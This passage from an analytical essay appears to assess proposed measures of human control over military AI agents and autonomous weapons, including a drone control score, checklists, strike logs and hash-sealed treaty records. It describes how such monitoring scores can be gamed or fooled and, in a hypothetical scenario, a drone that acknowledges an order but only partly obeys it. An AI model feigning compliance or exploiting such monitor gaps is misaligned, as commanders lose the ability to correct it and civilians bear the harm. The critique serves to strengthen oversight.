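| Irreversibility | 1 − irreversible actions used ÷ budget |
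| Freshness | 1 − time since the last confirmed update ÷ longest tolerated time |
| Coherence | Share of the agents that respond correctly and follow their last orders |

For the irreversibility input, the commander sets a budget of points. Each action uses between 0 points, for actions such as reading a database, and 1 point, for actions such as transmitting permission to release a weapon. To test whether agents still respond, the system sends them small, harmless commands that look like ordinary ones, such as an instruction to turn a secondary sensor slightly.

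The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six inputs. It determines how much the agents may do.

| Score | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | The mission continues |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | More frequent updates and test commands |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Restricted | Reversible actions only |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Minimal | The agents hold position, and a person authorises each action |
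| Below 0.2 | Safe state | The agents return, wait or switch off |

Separate software enforces the limits by taking tools away from the agents, so an agent's reasoning cannot override the limits. A score below 0.6 also triggers a compulsory review after the mission.

Sahoo illustrates the score with eight drones watching a contested river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds them false sensor data about an important target, and three drones accept it. At 28 minutes, the commander tells all eight to ignore the target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs about the target and blocks the false source. By 45 minutes, the score is back to 0.86.

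| Minute | Interpretation | Correction | Belief | Irreversibility | Freshness | Coherence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.71 |

### What the lowest input can hide

Taking the minimum is a sensible precaution. The six inputs at minute 28 average 0.78, so if the score were the average, the drones would have continued under closer monitoring. If five inputs were 1 and the sixth were zero, the average would be 0.83, and the mission would count as normal.

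But the inputs still contain averages, which can hide a serious failure. An agent that understands 99 of 100 test instructions perfectly but takes "abort" to mean "continue" gets an interpretation score of 0.99. If one drone in a formation of eight stops obeying altogether, coherence falls only to 0.875, which still counts as normal. In Sahoo's scenario, coherence stays at 1.0 even while one drone gives most of its attention to a target it has orders to ignore.

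The correction input also does not account for direction, because it compares only the size of the change the commander wanted with that of the change that occurred. A drone that was ordered to fly ten kilometres north but flew ten kilometres south could score 1.

The overall score would have been 0.58 even if the correction input had stayed at 0.90, which contradicts Sahoo's further claim that the minimum reflected the combined effect of the belief and correction problems at minute 28. A commander who looked only at the overall score could not tell whether there was one problem or two.

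A minimum has no weights, but whoever chooses the scale for each measure still decides how much it matters compared with the others. The drones confirm an update every 15 minutes. If the longest tolerated time is 75 minutes, freshness is 0.81 just before the next update, and the mission is normal. If the limit is 30 minutes, freshness at that point is 0.53, and the same drones are restricted to reversible actions.

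Partway through, the scenario appears to change the target it uses to scale the correction ratio. At the start, a ratio of 0.92 gives an input of 0.92, which implies a target of 1. At minute 28, a ratio of 0.4 gives an input of 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. This may be because Sahoo sets 0.6 as the pass mark for moderate corrections. With the original target, the input and the total would both have been 0.40, on the boundary of the level at which a person has to authorise every action.

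### Gaming the score

The irreversibility input is the easiest to raise. By minute 33 it stood at 0.71 for the drones, which means they had used 1.45 points of a 5-point budget. By minute 45 the total score was at least 0.86, so this input must have been too. Since used points do not come back, the commander must have reset the count or raised the budget above 10 points, though the scenario mentions neither. Either change raises the measured quality of control by allowing the drones to take more irreversible actions.

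The belief input is worse, because it rises when the operator comes to share the drones' mistake. Suppose that at minute 23 the deceived drones are 86% confident that the target is real and the operator thinks the chance is 50%. The gap is 0.36, and subtracting it from 1 gives the scenario's input of 0.64. If she accepts what the drones report, the gap disappears and the input rises to 1. The total is then 0.85, and the mission returns to normal operations while the humans and the machines are all deceived.

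None of the other inputs would expose this. An operator can restore freshness by confirming a summary she has not read. She can keep the correction ratio high by giving only easy corrections, or by relying on the harmless test commands. An operator who agrees with everything therefore tends to score better than one who argues, so automation bias is counted as good control.

The score is better suited to finding faulty agents than to assessing the people in charge of them. It is useful to compare the change an order was meant to produce with the change it did produce, because an agent's acknowledgement is weak evidence that the order had its intended effect. The comparison would need to measure the direction of the change as well as its size.

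Enemies could also manipulate the score by feeding the drones false data, and so restrict them to reversible actions. Sahoo calls this "denial of governance" and suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved ranges. But Sahoo also wants states to standardise the score for verifying treaties, and an inspector from a rival state could hardly check compliance with secret thresholds.

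No evidence yet shows that a low score predicts mistakes. Sahoo invented the scenario to show how the parts fit together, and acknowledges that the six inputs need calibration. Researchers could run a few hundred simulated missions, deceive the agents in half of them, and see whether the score fell before the agents or their operators made mistakes. The planted images in airport screening have passed a similar test.

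### A checklist and a toolkit

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, an article in the journal *Laws*, divides control into five facets. Awareness means knowing the weapon and the situation around the target. Weaponeering is the military term for choosing and configuring a weapon to suit a target. Context control means limiting the circumstances in which the weapon is used, such as place and time. The other two facets are predictability and accountability.

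The five facets build on one another. Awareness informs the choice of weapon and the limits on its use, awareness and limits together make prediction possible, and accountability depends on the facets before it. Ticking four of the five could therefore be worthless if the missing one is awareness. According to the article, awareness fails when the person in charge does not understand the system, trusts it too much, or does not know enough about the surroundings.

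An officer who relied on the main target database before the strike on Minab could have ticked all five boxes. The database described the target as a military base, the missile suited the building, the time and coordinates were fixed, the missile would predictably hit what it was aimed at, and someone's name was on the approval. But the database's description was wrong, and the missile's predictability made it more certain that the misidentified building would be hit.

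The checklist would be harder to copy from one mission to the next if each box required evidence, such as the date of the newest image and the name of the person who compared it with an older one. To assess predictability, commanders could write down what they expect before an attack, and reviewers could later compare those expectations with what happened.

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) has a wider scope. The toolkit collects good practices for nine stages in a system's life, from before development to retirement, and covers both autonomous weapons and decision support. The project is based at the University of Southern Denmark, and 49 people from technical, military, legal and political fields contributed through surveys, interviews and workshops.

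It defines human agency as people's ability to understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects, to deliberate and decide in good time, and to act in a way that changes how the system is used. Each of these abilities can be tested separately. Testers could ask people to predict what the system will do in unfamiliar conditions, give them less and less time until their decisions get worse, and send a stop command to check whether the system stops.

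The toolkit's main recommendations are to set limits on a system's use early, to keep communication open between the people involved at different stages, to train all of them, and to turn the practices into concrete steps for particular systems. These are reasonable, and the one on communication applies directly to Minab, where an analyst's note never reached the main target database even though the force nominally had a way to report errors.

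A ministry could game the toolkit by reporting that it has a feedback channel at every stage, even if nobody reads the messages. A better measure would be how many messages led to a correction, and how quickly. The contributors' experience is a good source of practices to try, but it does not show how much any of them reduces mistakes. The toolkit does not weight its items or add them into a total score, so at least excellent training records cannot make up for a missing stop button.

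### What a log should contain

All these assessments depend on what the assessors can see. If they have only a unit's own questionnaire answers, they can check little. A record made at the time gives them something to compare those answers with.

| Record | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the screen showed, with alerts | Whether a warning about old intelligence reached the officer | She may not have noticed it |
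| Time spent on each case | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the file | A file may stay open while she does something else |
| Images and reports opened | Whether she looked beyond the software's summary | She may have closed them unread |
| First opinion, final decision and reason | Whether the software changed her mind | Staff may paste in a standard reason |
| Settings, thresholds and rejected candidates | Choices that people and software made before she saw the case | A list of rejected candidates may be too long to review |
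| Deadlines and orders for a number of targets | Pressure from above | Spoken orders leave no entry |

The first row requires a copy of the screen the officer saw. If a log stores only a link to a database entry, and someone corrects that entry after a bad strike, investigators who follow the link will see a warning that the officer never saw. Sahoo's proposal to attach sources to each of an agent's beliefs would also help, because a reviewer could then discover that three supporting reports were all based on one phone call.

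Logs are much better evidence that a review was careless than that it was careful. A 600-word report takes about two and a half minutes to read at normal speed. An officer who had it open for four seconds did not read it, but one who had it open for ten minutes may have read it or may have been doing something else.

Override counts, like agreement rates, mean little without the software's error rate. Seeing 400 approvals in a row is worrying if the software is wrong once in 20 cases, but normal even for the best reviewer if the software is wrong once in 2,000.

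Officers will adapt once they know which log entries inspectors check. If a unit requires at least 60 seconds of review per target, officers may just wait for the approval button to become active. A log with 500 approvals between 60 and 62 seconds would reveal this to inspectors, because real review times vary with the difficulty of the case. But officers could avoid this pattern by varying how long they wait.

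Testers can find out which log entries indicate real review by planting errors in an exercise and checking which entries are associated with catching them. Suppose 40 officers each receive 25 wrong recommendations. If officers catch 60% of the errors when they open the original report and 20% when they do not, opening the report is a useful sign of review. If the rates are the same, inspectors should ignore it. Testers need to repeat the exercise because opening the report may stop being a useful sign once officers start doing it for the sake of the log.

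### Testing and investigations after strikes

An exercise gives little evidence of how a system will perform in a war if the force has changed its software in between. Boardman and McNeish include testing and certification among the means of control, and want a new assessment when a system becomes part of a larger one. These assessments are useful only if the test report identifies the exact version of the software, its settings, the display and the crew's training, so that investigators can compare those details with the log of a strike. If a commander lowered the threshold for marking targets after the test, the error rate measured in the test no longer applies.

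Whoever runs the test should also have no stake in its success. A programme manager who needs a pass to keep the budget can make one more likely by choosing clear weather and experienced operators, without falsifying any results.

After a strike, investigators need records from well before it. Boardman and McNeish reproduce a framework by Ilse Verdiesen and colleagues that divides oversight into what happens before, during and after deployment, at three levels: government, the people and organisations that use the system, and the technology. A log of the half hour before the strike would miss most of this, including the legal review of the weapon, the decision to cut a team that checked civilian surroundings, and earlier reports of any fault involved.

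Investigators could determine from the Vincennes's data tapes whether the airliner was climbing, but not who had looked at its altitude. They needed testimony for that, and a log of what each console displayed would have helped them.

Sahoo proposes a review with four steps: reconstruct the events, find the causes, decide who was accountable, and change the rules or thresholds. The weak point is the trigger, a Control Quality Score below 0.6. If an operator and her agents shared a false belief and destroyed a clinic, the score might stay high and no review would follow. A credible report of civilian deaths is a better trigger because it does not depend on the system that may have failed.

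Someone outside the unit also has to learn the result. Sahoo would let armed forces classify the technical details but would have them tell civilian overseers that an incident occurred, who was accountable and what the forces changed. In the case of Minab, the Pentagon could keep secret how Maven works, which it has reasons to protect, and still reveal whether staff dismissed alerts about old intelligence. Making that public would not help an enemy much.

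### Sealed records

Other states have more difficulty verifying human control than a parliament or a court does. They cannot tell by looking at a drone whether a person or a program decides when it fires, and a software update could quickly change which one does. Records of individual attacks are therefore more useful to them than inspecting the hardware. But those records would reveal what a state's sensors can see, where its intelligence comes from, how fast it works and what its software overlooks.

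In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way for a treaty on autonomous weapons to reduce this conflict. States would keep detailed records of their attacks as evidence that a human operator had made the decision, and would seal them with a cryptographic code. An international body would hold the codes and could later ask to see particular records.

The code is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file, or find a second file with the same hash in any practical amount of time. A system of this kind would work as follows:

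1. The weapon's control system records what the operator saw and did, and adds the time.
2. It calculates the hash of the record and sends only the hash to the treaty body.
3. The state keeps the record itself.
4. If another state questions the attack, the first state shows the record to inspectors.
5. The inspectors calculate its hash again and compare it with the one they received at the time.

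If the two match, the state has not changed the record since the day of the attack, so it could not have added a careful review after hearing that the target was a school.

A very short record might contain only a place, a time and the word "approved", and a rival could calculate the hashes of millions of such combinations until one matched. Adding a long random number to each record before calculating the hash prevents this. The number of hashes could also reveal how many attacks a state carries out. To avoid that, the state could combine each day's hashes into one and send a single code every evening, however many attacks there were. If it combines them in a hash tree, which is the usual method, it can still reveal one record without revealing the others.

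Alternatively, the state could send the treaty body an encrypted copy of the whole record and supply the key only for a disputed attack. This would preserve the evidence if the state lost or destroyed its own copy, which a hash cannot do. But few armed forces would hand over years of records that a rival might one day decrypt, so a hash is probably easier to negotiate.

When a weapon selects its own targets, there is no human decision to record at the moment of attack. The sealed file would instead have to contain the limits the commander loaded, the information she had when she chose them, the time of activation and the weapon's log. Inspectors could then check whether the weapon stayed within its limits and whether the commander had spent more than a few seconds setting them.

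### What secrecy still prevents

A matching hash proves that a record is unaltered, but the record may have been false from the start. A state could use software to press the approval button and log a person's name. Inspectors might catch this by visiting a control room, comparing the logged names with duty rosters or looking for reaction times too regular to be human, but each of these requires more access than checking a hash.

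A state could also leave an attack out of its records. But outsiders can use satellite images, missile fragments and survivors' accounts to establish where and when an attack happened. The state would then have to show a record that matches a code from that day, or admit that it has none. This works for a strike on a town that people can photograph, but it would work less well at sea or when both sides were firing the same type of weapon.

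Random checks would discourage states from hiding bad practice among thousands of ordinary attacks. The treaty body could choose which records to open after it had received the codes. If 5% of the records show no real human decision, opening 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% do, the chance falls to 45%, and inspectors would need to open about 300 records to bring it back to 95%. Each record they open may reveal something about a sensor or a source, so states would press for small samples, which reliably detect only common violations.

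It is also easier for inspectors to agree that nobody approved an attack than to judge whether an approval was adequate. To argue that an approval after 90 seconds was inadequate, they would need to see the original image and know what other intelligence the officer could have consulted, and states guard this material most closely. A state could let a small group of cleared inspectors view it inside the country, on the state's own equipment, and report only a conclusion, but the other parties to the treaty would then have to trust the inspectors.

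A state can still refuse to open a record. Gubrud and Altmann's system makes a refusal visible, because the treaty body holds a code and can name the record it asked for. Governments would decide whether to treat that refusal as a violation or accept national security as a good enough reason.
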